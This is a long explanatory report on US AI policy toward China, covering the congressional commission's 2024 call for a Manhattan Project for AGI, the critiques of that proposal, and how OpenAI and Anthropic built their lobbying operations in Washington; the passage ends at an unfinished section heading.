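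John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, welcomed the rule, saying, "Our most advanced AI chips are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced*, 2026). Three days later, Trump called Xi a friend in Shenzhen. When asked before the trip about the split in his administration, Trump had said, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there," according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

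Bessent said on 20 November that the proper restrictions were in place and that older Nvidia chips needed no further ones, while the sponsors of the three chip bills in Congress were pressing for tighter restrictions. Trump suggested to Fox News that week that China might get Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The AI Overwatch Act would guarantee a ban on those sales for only 18 months, so even if Congress passes it, Trump could still allow them in two or three years.

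## Why did a congressional commission call for a Manhattan Project for AGI?

On 19 November 2024, two weeks after Trump won the election, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) asked Congress to fund a race to AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Export controls are meant to slow China down, and the commission wanted the government to speed up the United States as well. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who first raised the idea, later argued that Americans should assume China may be further ahead than it looks, and should not wait for proof. The commission published almost nothing about China's plans for AGI, and its critics doubted that such caution alone could justify a programme of this size.

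### The commission and its 2024 report

Congress created the USCC in October 2000, around the time it approved permanent normal trade relations with China, to monitor the effects. The commission studies how trade and economic ties with China affect American national security. It can recommend laws but cannot introduce a bill or issue a rule. Its 12 members serve two-year terms. The four party leaders in Congress each choose three of them, so neither party has a majority. Schumer chose Kuiken, who had been his senior national security adviser. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, chose Leland Miller, co-founder of the research firm China Beige Book, according to ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*.

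In that interview Kuiken compared the daily crises in Congress to "the alligators closest to the boat" and said that the commission looks at the horizon. He credited the commission with the idea for the BIOSECURE Act. A 2018 law also included many of its 2017 proposals on screening foreign investment, according to the USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025). Both claims come from the commission, but they give some reason to take its proposals seriously.

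The commissioners held six public hearings for the 2024 report and heard 59 witnesses, on subjects ranging from unsafe consumer goods to China's stockpiles. They also travelled to Taiwan and Japan and visited three American military commands. They made 32 recommendations and marked ten as the most important, with the AGI project first. All 12 members voted for the report, according to the covering letter to the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). But the report was almost 800 pages long, and a member with doubts about AGI might well have accepted that proposal for the sake of the other recommendations.

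The commission's text was current to 11 October 2024, before the presidential election. Its race rhetoric was therefore not a response to Trump's victory, although Congress received the text after he won and many people read it that way.

### What the recommendation asks for

In its first recommendation, which is only a few sentences long, the commission calls on Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It then defines AGI and names two things Congress should do.

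The commission's definition of AGI contains two different standards. AGI systems are "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and they would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". Garrison Lovely, a journalist who covers AI and geopolitics in the newsletter *Obsolete*, asked which of the two the commission meant. A system that drafts contracts as well as an ordinary lawyer and proves theorems as well as an ordinary mathematician might meet the first standard, but to meet the second it would have to beat the best lawyer and the best mathematician alive. An agency paying companies to reach AGI would need to know which standard they had to meet.

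The trade publication MeriTalk quoted the commission as writing that AGI would "usurp" the sharpest minds, but the executive summary uses "surpass". Someone probably corrected a slip. The discrepancy is minor, but it suggests that few people had read the commission's top recommendation closely.

The commission's first request was for "broad multiyear contracting authority", with funding, for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies "and others". Congress normally provides money one year at a time. A company that must spend several years building a data centre and its power supply takes a risk if its only customer has a budget only for the current year. Multiyear authority lets an agency commit for longer, so the company can borrow and build against the contract. The commission gave no sum, and Tong noted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that there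 was no specific investment strategy.

Second, the commission asked that the Secretary of Defense give a "DX rating" to items in the AI "ecosystem". The rating belongs to the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which lets the government move its orders up a supplier's queue. A supplier must fill orders with the lower rating, DO, before ordinary commercial orders, and DX orders before both. The Pentagon reserves DX for a small number of programmes, such as nuclear missiles.

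Suppose a chipmaker can deliver 10,000 AI processors in March. It has promised 7,000 to a cloud company, 2,000 to a group of universities and 1,000 to the Navy under a DO rating. The AGI project then places a DX order for 6,000 in the same month. The chipmaker must send the project its 6,000 and the Navy its 1,000, which leaves 3,000 for the cloud company and the universities, who expected 9,000 and must wait for the rest. The government pays for the chips it takes, and the cloud company keeps everything it already owns, but the company can't carry out its spring plans on schedule.

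Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in Trump's White House, wrote in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that a DX rating would give the government priority access to every Nvidia processor, time in existing data centres, the companies' models, and even industrial electrical transformers. Ball thought this came close to command-and-control powers over whatever the project needed, although the rating does not let the government seize private assets.

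The rating could also help some companies. A contractor with a rated order passes the rating to its suppliers, so a company chosen for the project could get its chips and transformers before a rival that was not. The commission did not explain who would choose the companies.

The commission also didn't specify a budget, a deadline or an agency to run the project. It asked for no safeguards against losing control of the system and no security measures to stop China from stealing it. It described its two requests as "among" the specific actions it had in mind, so it may have expected Congress to add the missing details. But its fourth recommendation, on export controls, is detailed enough to give the Commerce Department 30 days to tell Congress about certain licences.

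### Where the idea came from

Early in 2025, after DeepSeek released a model that startled many Americans, Axios asked Kuiken whether it had made the proposal more urgent. He replied that when he put the idea to the other commissioners, he had told them "we should assume that at any time we are going to be surprised" by China's progress. They should not count on the intelligence agencies to announce one day that China had moved ahead. In his view, the United States had to act decisively first.

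Kuiken later told ChinaTalk that two other commissioners, Cliff Sims and Jacob Helberg, had worked on the recommendation with him. Sims had been an aide in Trump's first White House. Helberg was a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the armed forces and intelligence agencies, and he later joined Trump's State Department. The proposal came from people with ties to both parties, much like the Senate's AI roadmap from Kuiken's former boss.

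Helberg's position at Palantir gave him a possible interest in the outcome. A large federal AI programme would need software contractors, and the recommendation's phrase "and others" could include them. Tong mentioned the Palantir post in the Reuters story. Nothing public shows that Palantir asked for the recommendation or saw it in advance, and Kuiken says the idea started with him. Still, the commission's report would have served readers better if it had said who wrote the recommendation and who employed them.

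The commission's hearing of 1 February 2024, on emerging technologies, is the obvious place to look for the groundwork. Helberg chaired it with Michael Wessel and gave an opening statement, according to the USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024). A witness from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, covered investment in Chinese AI, the institutions behind its commercial development, and Chinese regulation of the technology, according to CSET's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*. This is useful evidence on how strong China's AI industry is, but a case for a crash programme would need more specific evidence on what China is trying to build and how soon it might succeed.

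Ball suspected that the proposal had not grown out of the commission's research. As far as he could tell, the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" appeared only in the report's recommendation, although a whole chapter dealt with competition in AI and other technologies. He tentatively concluded in Hyperdimensional that some of the commissioners had inserted the proposal as a trial balloon. Kuiken's later account supports part of this guess, since a few members did bring the idea to the rest. It is less clear whether they meant to test public opinion or really expected Congress to act. Kuiken spoke afterwards as someone who wanted the project to happen.

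Many people in AI policy assumed the idea came from *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024 and that was widely read in Washington and Silicon Valley. Aschenbrenner argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible, that AGI could then automate AI research and produce much more capable systems soon afterwards, and that no start-up could manage the technology alone. He expected the government to take charge by 2027 or 2028 through "The Project", perhaps a joint venture with the AI and cloud companies, which he compared to the making of the atomic bomb.

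Aschenbrenner's argument plainly resembles the commission's proposal, and the dates fit, but no document shows that the commissioners took the idea from him. Kuiken did not mention him in either interview. The commission's recommendation also omits two important parts of Aschenbrenner's argument. He wrote at length about security, because he thought careless laboratories were about to hand their secrets to China, and about the difficulty of controlling systems smarter than people.

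The comparison with the atomic bomb was also common by then, so the commissioners could have picked it up in many places. McCaul had used it in the House in May 2024, and that summer some of Trump's allies drafted an order for a series of "Manhattan Projects" in military technology.

### Was China racing to AGI?

On the day the commission published its report, Helberg told Reuters, "China is racing towards AGI." Lovely searched the report, which had 793 pages and 344 endnotes, for evidence for this claim and found none. The report's few references to AGI all came in passages recommending that the United States build it.

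The technology chapter makes a more general argument. Its abstract, in the USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), says that a country with a lead in key technologies will "tip the balance of power in its favor", particularly where the first to succeed gains a lasting advantage. The commission also thought that the two countries were "neck and neck" across emerging technologies, each ahead in some of them, as quoted in The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. (The headline is wrong, since Congress itself had not called for such a program.) The case for a Manhattan Project also depends on three claims that the commission did not argue for: that the first country to build AGI would keep its advantage, that China is trying to build it, and that a government programme would get the United States there sooner.

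Lovely's own evidence on Chinese intentions was mixed. He pointed to China's 2017 AI plan, which calls for the country to lead the world by 2030 but sets a target of one trillion yuan for the core AI industry, about what market forecasters expected for China anyway. This looks like ordinary industrial policy. One reader replied that a statement from 2017 reveals almost nothing about what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024, after ChatGPT had changed nearly everyone's expectations. Lovely accepted that the plan was not the best guide, but he answered that a commission that had studied China for a year and made AGI its top priority should have been able to find some evidence, and that its failure to do so was itself informative.

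The commission received classified briefings and puts some of what it learns into a classified annex, so there could be evidence of a Chinese AGI programme that the public cannot see. Kuiken's account makes this less likely. He urged the other commissioners to act without waiting for the intelligence agencies to report a Chinese lead, which would have been a strange argument if the agencies had already reported a race.

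Later work, including some by the commission's own researchers, casts doubt on Helberg's claim. In a March 2026 working paper, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission distinguished AGI from "general AI", a Chinese term for systems with broad abilities, and said the Chinese concept favours models tailored to particular industries. The following month, Brookings researcher Chan (2026) told the House China committee in *China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge* that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI.

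Some Chinese companies do say they are pursuing AGI. DeepSeek describes it as its purpose, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that it was the company's main objective. So a fair version of Helberg's claim would be that some Chinese companies are racing to AGI while the state mostly wants something else from them. That is a reason to watch China closely, and perhaps to restrict its access to chips, but it is a much weaker reason for a wartime programme, because the original Manhattan Project began out of fear that the German government was building a bomb.

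Lovely compared the commission's claim with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States. New intelligence later showed that it had four, while the Americans had dozens. OpenAI's chief lobbyist had used a similar phrase that month, warning of a "compute gap". The analogy is limited because the missile-gap claim was about existing weapons, which satellites could check, while Kuiken feared a future surprise. DeepSeek produced a modest one within about two months.

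Lovely also listed technical errors. The commission's report refers several times to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and calls OpenAI, a company, "a closed model". It also says generative AI can "transmit algorithms into text", which is meaningless. Some readers thought these errors were irrelevant. One argued that a person can understand very few of the details and still see that AGI would matter enormously, and that criticizing the commission's expertise made a sensible discussion harder. Lovely replied that he didn't expect the commissioners to be engineers, but did expect them to show a draft to someone who knew ChatGPT-3 didn't exist.

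The commission's mistakes do not make AGI less important or China less capable, but they are a reason to trust its judgment less. Congress had to rely on that judgment because the commission gave no argument for its proposal. Miller told ChinaTalk that the commission's staff often object when a commissioner wants to make a claim the evidence does not support. On AGI, the staff either did not object or were overruled.

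### Would a government project have got there first?

Suppose that China was racing, or soon would be. Ball's questions in Hyperdimensional were about whether a Manhattan Project would then help.

He first argued that AI might be more like electricity or the computer than like the weapon the Manhattan Project produced. A handful of bombs was enough to change the war, while electricity and computers are essential to a modern army but mostly useful for making and running other things. A country could not win at that kind of technology through a single secret project. Many of the military uses in the commission's report, such as autonomous drones and better target recognition, also do not obviously depend on very large general models.

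In 2025 the commission wrote that whoever leads in quantum computing and AI will gain an "asymmetric and likely persistent advantage in intelligence and targeting", but it has offered little evidence that the advantage would persist. If it does, the comparison with the bomb is reasonable. If rivals can copy the technology within months, as they have copied much of AI so far, Ball's comparison with electricity is better. How long a lead would last is probably the most important disagreement between Ball and the commission.

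Ball also doubted that the project would need its enormous computers. Researchers had found "scaling laws", under which a model's errors in predicting the next piece of text fall steadily as developers add data, computing power and size. But each further improvement requires much more of these than the last, and better prediction does not lead predictably to useful abilities. Ball expected the next generation of large models to disappoint people. He wondered whether OpenAI's new o1 model, which used more computing power when answering, would need quite different data centres from the ones a government might rush to build.

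This part of Ball's case has held up badly. AI systems have improved enormously since 2024, and companies have spent huge sums on the data centres he was unsure about, but they have done so without a Manhattan Project. When Kuiken told ChinaTalk that the commission had been "way ahead of the curve" on AGI, the host, Jordan Schneider, replied that no government action had been necessary, because a few trillion dollars of global capitalism had handled it. The boom in private spending has made it harder to answer Ball's question about what value the government would add if private companies could do the work.

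Ball was also not sure that the United States would win a race between governments. He quoted Dylan Patel, a chip industry analyst, who thought China could build a one-gigawatt data centre within six months and fill it with the Nvidia H20 chips that its companies were buying separately. China had not done so because nobody had ordered it. On this view, an American crash programme might lead Beijing to centralise, which it does well. However, Washington had some control over the chips through its export rules.

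A Manhattan Project for AGI also raised practical questions. Would the government merge the leading companies, and who would choose between their technical approaches? Could their many foreign employees work on the project? Would the military release AGI to the public? The government was then trying to break up Google, which owned more computing power than anyone else, so it was unclear which agency would get its way.

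Kuiken clarified some of this in an interview with Axios. He had contracts with AI companies in mind, and he pointed out that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme also relied on industry. Private firms did build and run much of the bomb project, but under an Army general, in secret, and for a government that kept what they made. A contract programme would not require the companies to merge, and it could support more than one technical approach. Kuiken said the commission had more or less left the details to the executive branch. This is normal for an advisory body, but it means the members were asking Congress to approve a name and a priority rating before anyone knew what the programme would be.

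The same interviewer raised the danger that humans could lose control of AGI. Kuiken said he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government, and that there were "definitely risks along the way" that people would have to confront. His preference does not address the danger, because building AGI in a democracy does not make it safer if nobody can control it. Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, was asked whether a race called for stronger regulation. He thought the Trump administration was not "completely allergic" to rules and was more worried about complacency while China surged ahead.

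### Would China have let it happen?

In March 2025, three people who took competition with China seriously raised a different objection. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google who had led an earlier federal commission on AI and national security, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplied training data to AI developers and worked for the Pentagon. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argued that a Manhattan Project for AGI wrongly assumes that rivals would not respond while the United States built it.

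They argue that if one state alone had AI far beyond human ability, it might be able to dominate every other state, and if it lost control of the system, it might endanger them all. Rivals would have strong reasons to prevent either outcome. They could spy on the project, corrupt its training runs through cyberattacks and, as a last resort, attack its data centres and power plants. A huge national project would be difficult to hide, because its buildings and electricity supply would be visible from space. The bid for a decisive lead would therefore probably fail, and could start a war.

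*Superintelligence Strategy* called the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. It recommended that the United States keep competing by making more chips at home, keeping advanced chips away from terrorists and hostile states, and using AI in its armed forces, but advised against announcing a drive for monopoly.

Neither Kuiken nor Schriver has answered this argument directly, including in their replies to Axios. An answer based on Kuiken's premise would be that China may already be moving faster than anyone in Washington knows, so American restraint would not slow it down and provoking it would do little harm. One of Lovely's readers argued nearly the opposite, that China had not been racing so far and that whether it started would depend in good part on what it thought the United States intended. The reader added that the Soviet Union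 built its own bomb soon after the first one, with the help of stolen secrets, which is a discouraging precedent for a project with no security plan.

Miller unintentionally lent some support to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. In the ChinaTalk interview, he described a "nightmare scenario" in which China reached AGI or broke modern encryption first. He thought the American reaction would be severe and would probably lead to a much more confrontational relationship. If so, it is unclear why the commission expected China to respond calmly to an American breakthrough.

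The sabotage argument also has a weakness. American companies were already trying to build AGI, and some openly said they wanted to go beyond it. If Beijing feared American AGI enough to attack a government project, it had a similar reason to attack the companies' data centres. Some of the danger therefore exists without a government programme, though such a programme would be more alarming because it would make AGI a declared national goal and put the military in the supply chain.

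### What became of the proposal

Congress did not create the programme in the year that followed, and none of the commission's unclassified recommendations of November 2025 called for a race to AGI. In the first of its 28 recommendations, the commission proposed a single body to run export controls and sanctions, which several departments now share. A member explained in Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) that national security priorities must be more than a "throw in in a trade negotiation". The remark was fairly clearly aimed at Trump's trading of chip controls for magnets that year.

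The commission may not have dropped the idea entirely. Its eighth recommendation in 2025, on competition with China in advanced technology, is classified. When Schneider jokingly asked whether it was another Manhattan Project, Kuiken referred him to the classified annex.

The commission wanted tracking technology for chips and a flat "policy of denial" for exports that officials now only presume they will refuse. It also proposed that Chinese customers should only be able to rent the most powerful chips still eligible for export, through the cloud and under American supervision. The government has since done nearly the opposite by approving sales of the H200 and then restricting Chinese companies' access to rented chips overseas.

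The closest thing to a successor was "Quantum First", a goal of American leadership in quantum computing by 2030. The USCC was far more specific here than it had been about AGI. It set a deadline, chose three fields in which quantum computers should prove useful (cryptography, drug discovery and materials science) and proposed a new institute for quantum software. Kuiken and Miller had led a research trip to the West Coast on the subject. The commission also said openly that, for the purposes of the recommendation, it "presumes" China is racing to build a quantum computer able to break codes and is probably hiding its best work. Kuiken had made the same argument about AGI, but here readers can see that it is a presumption and decide whether to accept it.

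By November 2026 Schriver chaired the commission and Kuiken was vice chair. The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on China's attempt to control every layer of AI, from chips to models. Its 30 recommendations, as summarised in Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), concentrate on more immediate problems. The commission wants independent security reviews of Chinese open-weight models before Americans use them in critical infrastructure or with sensitive personal data. It also wants exporters of advanced chips to certify that their sales to China do not use up manufacturing capacity that American buyers need. The summary does not mention an AGI programme, although the man who proposed one now helps lead the commission.

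The White House took up the comparison on 24 November 2025, when Trump signed an executive order that launched the Genesis Mission and likened it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order requires the Department of Energy to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers with the government's scientific data, train AI models on that data, and use them to speed up research in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and materials. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to show a first working version of the system on one of them.

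The Genesis Mission has a manager and deadlines, which the commission's proposal lacked, but its purpose is to apply AI to science, and it sets no goal of reaching AGI. It gives nobody a DX rating, and the order contained no new money, so the mission depended on whatever Congress provided. No public document traces it to the commission, and the Manhattan Project was such a familiar comparison by late 2025 that the order could have used it without borrowing from the commission. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations to work on the mission, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia.

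## How did AI companies build their lobbying operations in Washington?

The U.S.-China commission wanted Congress to pay leading AI companies to race to AGI, but some of those companies had barely begun to lobby Congress. Anthropic hired two outside firms in January 2023 but had no registered lobbyist on its own staff until March 2024. OpenAI's first lobbyists started in October 2023. In 2024, these two companies and Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models for businesses, spent $2.71 million on federal lobbying. That was more than four times their 2023 total but only about a ninth of what Meta spent in 2024.

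### What a lobbying disclosure contains

Most of these figures come from filings required by the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. A company with its own lobbyists, or an outside firm with a new client, first files a registration that lists the lobbyists, the government posts they held in the previous 20 years and the subjects they expect to raise. Every quarter, the company or firm then reports how much it spent or was paid, to the nearest $10,000, along with the subjects, the lobbyists, and the chambers and agencies they contacted. Since January 2025, a company with its own lobbyists has not had to register if it spends no more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying, according to guidance from the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House.

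Lobbying disclosure reports are fairly reliable on what they cover. GAO's *2024 Lobbying Disclosure* (2025), by Congress's auditors, estimated that 97 percent of lobbyists with new registrations filed the required quarterly reports, and found that most could document the key elements of their reports.

Lobbying reports are much less useful for learning what a company wanted. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) covers the last quarter of 2025, when the company spent $890,000. Four lobbyists contacted both chambers of Congress, the White House and the departments of Commerce and Labor about artificial intelligence, cloud computing, cybersecurity, copyright and privacy. The report lists no bills, and the form has no space to say whether the company supported or opposed one.

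Much political work also falls outside the legal definition of lobbying. An employee counts as a lobbyist only after making more than one lobbying contact and spending at least a fifth of their working time for the client on lobbying. Most policy researchers, speechwriters and event organisers don't meet that test. OpenAI's global affairs department had 35 people by mid-2024 and planned to reach 50 by the end of the year, according to the newsletter article *AI Lobby Expands*. Companies also don't have to report grants to think tanks as lobbying, and an executive can meet senators occasionally without registering. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to a Senate panel in May 2023, five months before the company had a registered lobbyist.

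State lobbying appears in separate state records. Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence, found that OpenAI had reported spending more than $300,000 on lobbying in California for the 2025–26 legislative cycle and nearly $140,000 in New York for 2025. Trade groups, including Chamber of Progress, which has OpenAI as a partner, lobby under their own names.

Lobbying totals can also easily count the same money twice, because a company's quarterly total should include what it pays outside firms, and those firms report the same payments as income. Ithildin's *OpenAI*, an anonymous compilation, adds the two and gets about $6.95 million for OpenAI from late 2023 to the end of 2025. The company's own reports total $5.01 million, which is the better figure. Double counting may also explain why the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, put OpenAI's 2023 spending at $380,000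 when the company reported $260,000.

### Fast growth from a small base

The table compares the three AI developers with the large technology companies and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. Most of the figures come from Axios's review of federal disclosures. Anthropic's total for 2024 is the sum of the amounts in four quarterly reports listed by Legilist, a database of filings.

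| Organisation | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $19.3 million | $24.2 million | +25% |
| Amazon | $17.8 million | $17.6 million | −1% |
| Google | $12.0 million | $12.1 million | +1% |
| ByteDance | $8.7 million | $10.2 million | +17% |
| Microsoft | $9.0 million | $9.5 million | +6% |
| Apple | $9.6 million | $7.7 million | −20% |
| OpenAI | $260,000 | $1.76 million | +577% |
| Andreessen Horowitz | $950,000 | $1.7 million | +79% |
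| Anthropic | $280,000 | $720,000 | +157% |
| Cohere | $70,000 | $230,000 | +229% |

OpenAI's nearly sevenfold increase is misleading because the table compares three months of spending with twelve. The company had not lobbied Congress before the fourth quarter of 2023, according to Bloomberg Law. It spent $260,000 that quarter and $510,000 in the last quarter of 2024, so its quarterly spending still roughly doubled in a year. Axios gives $1.7 million for 2024, but the quarterly figures add up to $1.76 million.

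Anthropic's two totals also come from different kinds of report. The $280,000 for 2023 is what its two outside firms received, while the $720,000 for 2024 is what the company itself reported. The increase is still real. Anthropic's quarterly spending rose from $100,000 at the start of 2024 to $250,000 at the end, and its total for the year was well above the $500,000 that *AI Lobby Expands* reported it expected to spend. Cohere spent almost twice the $120,000 it had budgeted, and Washington was only part of its effort. IJF put Cohere's lobbying in Canada, the United States, Europe and Britain at about $1 million since 2023.

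Meta's lobbying spending rose by $4.9 million, more than the three developers' combined spending in 2024. But this comparison exaggerates the gap in lobbying on AI, because Meta's lobbyists also work on children's safety, privacy and other issues, and a company does not have to break down its total by subject. Andreessen Horowitz spent about as much as OpenAI, so members of Congress were hearing from AI's investors as well as from the companies they fund.

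Lobbying on AI surged before 2024. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, counted 460 organisations lobbying on the subject in 2023, almost three times as many as in 2022, and 462 in 2024. Lawmakers and lobbyists quoted in ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* thought the campaign had worked, because no law regulating AI was advancing. That is weak evidence of the lobbyists' power, because Congress passed very little on AI of any kind that year and also failed to pass the ENFORCE Act, despite strong support in committee.

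### OpenAI's hires

Before OpenAI registered any lobbyists, the law firm DLA Piper prepared Altman for the Senate hearing in the spring of 2023, as Oprysko reported in *OpenAI registers to lobby* (2023). The firm began lobbying for OpenAI on 2 October. One of its two lobbyists on the account was Tony Samp, a former aide to Senator Heinrich, who co-wrote the AI roadmap. Chan Park started on 3 October as OpenAI's first in-house lobbyist. Park had been a lawyer for the Senate Judiciary Committee and then lobbied for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer.

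A second firm, Akin Gump, began work on 21 November 2023, four days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, who soon returned. Akin Gump's *Lobbying Registration* (2023) lists Reginald Babin, Schumer's chief counsel until 2022; Ed Pagano, formerly the Obama White House's liaison to the Senate; and Casey Higgins, an adviser to Republican Speaker Paul Ryan until January 2019.

This team suited Washington in 2023. Democrats held the Senate and the White House, Schumer was running the forums that led to the roadmap, and OpenAI now had former aides to Schumer and Heinrich. But Republicans held the House, and Higgins gave the company a connection to them a year before the election.

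OpenAI also hired its most senior Republican lobbyist early. Norm Coleman, a senator for Minnesota from 2003 to 2009, began representing the company on 11 January 2024, according to Hogan Lovells' *Lobbying Registration* (2024). That was four days before the Iowa caucuses, the first contest for the Republican nomination. Whoever won the presidency, a company that wanted anything from Congress would need Republican support.

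Chris Lehane, who had worked in the Clinton White House and run policy at Airbnb, joined OpenAI in April 2024, as Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Maker Enlists Humans to Win Over Fans in D.C. and Beyond* (2024) reported. By the end of August he was vice president of global policy, according to Reuters' *OpenAI names political veteran Lehane as head of global policy, NYT reports* (2024). He became the main voice of OpenAI's political message. The company's lobbying report for late 2025 lists four lobbyists but not Lehane, so anyone who tracked OpenAI's influence only through its disclosures would have missed his hiring.

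Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led both U.S. Cyber Command and the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board on 13 June 2024. OpenAI (2024) presented the appointment as a matter of cybersecurity and put him on the board's safety and security committee. That reason is plausible, since a company with valuable models is an obvious target for spies. Nakasone also had credibility with China hawks. He had testified to the House China committee in January, shortly before retiring (Associated Press, 2024).

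Around the end of 2024, OpenAI's Washington policy team tripled to 12 people. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI expands DC numbers as they expect friendlier reception by Trump administration* lists Matt Rimkunas and Meghan Dorn, both former aides to the Republican senator Lindsey Graham, among the new staff. The article gives no starting dates, so it is unclear whether OpenAI recruited them before or after the election. It also lists several hires from the Biden administration. Morgan Dwyer and Ben Schwartz came from the office that distributed the CHIPS Act subsidies, Sasha Baker had been a senior Pentagon official, and Aaron Chatterji, who had coordinated CHIPS policy at the White House, became chief economist.

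OpenAI's clearest response to the election was to hire Miller Strategies, a lobbying firm run by Jeff Miller, a major Republican fundraiser and longtime confidant of Kevin McCarthy. Miller Strategies' *Lobbying Registration* (2024) took effect on 11 November, six days after the vote. The other lobbyist on the account, Jonathan Hiler, had been legislative affairs director for Vice President Mike Pence and legislative director for Senator Tom Cotton, a prominent China hawk. The firm listed energy among its lobbying subjects, which Akin Gump and Hogan Lovells had not done when they registered. By then, OpenAI was asking for faster permits for data centres and more electricity to run them.

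### Anthropic's hires

Anthropic began nine months before OpenAI, but more quietly. Oprysko reported in *Anthropic adds first in-house lobbyist* (2024) that its first two outside firms were Aquia Group, where Stoney Burke handled the account, and Tower 19, where Jed Bhuta did. Burke had lobbied for Amazon's cloud business, and a *Lobbying Report* (2024) he signed lists earlier jobs with Chet Edwards, a Democratic congressman, and as chief of staff to Will Hurd, a Republican congressman. So Anthropic, too, had a lobbyist with Republican experience long before the 2024 election.

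Anthropic's first in-house lobbyist, Rachel Appleton, joined in the autumn of 2023 and registered on 19 March 2024. Anthropic's *Lobbying Registration* (2024) shows that she had been a lawyer for the Democratic congressman Derek Kilmer and the Senate Judiciary Committee, then worked in Biden's Justice Department and as chief policy officer of the Drug Enforcement Administration. By mid-2024 Anthropic had increased its outside lobbyists from three to five.

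Republicans became prominent on the in-house team in 2025. Jared Powell, a former chief of staff to Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a senior House Republican, worked in Congress until April that year and so must have joined after the election. Mary Croghan, who had worked in the first Trump administration, was on the team by the third quarter, according to Legis1. Leah Harrelson Graham, who had served in George W. Bush's White House and Commerce Department, also joined.

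By early 2026, Anthropic had seven in-house lobbyists and was also hiring from the party out of power. Two of the three newest had worked for Democrats: Benjamin Merkel, who had been Biden's liaison to the Senate, and Justin Maturo, who had been deputy chief of staff to two House Democrats. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the company hired three more outside firms.

Both companies had lobbyists with Republican ties before November 2024, and both strengthened those ties after Trump's victory. As a result, their lobbyists increasingly had experience with the officials they were lobbying. Large companies routinely strengthen ties to the incoming party when power changes hands, so this does not by itself show that either company changed its views.

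### The bills they named

If the companies went to Washington mainly to talk about China, their lobbying reports from 2023 and 2024 would probably include some of the bills aimed at China. ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC* lists four bills that DLA Piper named in its work for the company, and Legis1 lists two more from OpenAI's reports.

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act | Set transparency and risk-assessment duties for higher-risk AI systems |
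| Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act | Ban deceptive AI-made audio and video of federal candidates |
| CREATE AI Act | Give researchers shared computing power and data |
| Federal AI Risk Management Act | Make federal agencies follow government guidance on AI risks |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | Make developers disclose information about their models and training data |
| NO FAKES Act | Give people rights over AI copies of their voice and likeness |

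None of the six is about China. The list does not include the ENFORCE Act, although that bill would have let the government require a licence before OpenAI sold its best models abroad. Anthropic did not mention China in early 2024 either. It named the federal standards agency, a national research computing programme, and AI safety and governance, according to ProPublica's *Lobbying Arrangements*.

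These lists show which legislation the companies were following, mostly on how the government might regulate their products at home, but not which arguments the lobbyists used. A lobbyist could support the CREATE AI Act as a way to beat China, or oppose a transparency rule because it would slow American companies down, and the report would look the same. The entries can also be too vague to identify a bill, since "artificial intelligence" could cover the ENFORCE Act or almost anything else.

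OpenAI used the race with China as part of its pitch. "You absolutely want to make sure that America wins on AI," Lehane said around the end of 2024, according to the Washington Examiner. A year later, OpenAI's lobbying report listed four subjects under its first heading: AI, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity and copyright. China was not on that list because the rivalry was a reason for Congress to help with these subjects, and lobbyists do not have to disclose their reasons.

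Anthropic's lobbying reports changed. In 2025 Anthropic lobbied on Biden's AI diffusion rule, and Aquia's reports for the company listed the GAIN AI Act, according to Congress.wiki. In its first-quarter 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) listed the AI Overwatch Act, export controls and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). It was still lobbying on the diffusion rule ten months after the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

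Congress was considering export controls by then, and a company would naturally follow bills that were advancing. But the ENFORCE Act was already advancing in May 2024, and Anthropic's early reports had only general entries that might have covered it. The disclosures therefore show when Anthropic began naming China-related measures, but not when it first cared about them.

### How Anthropic overtook OpenAI

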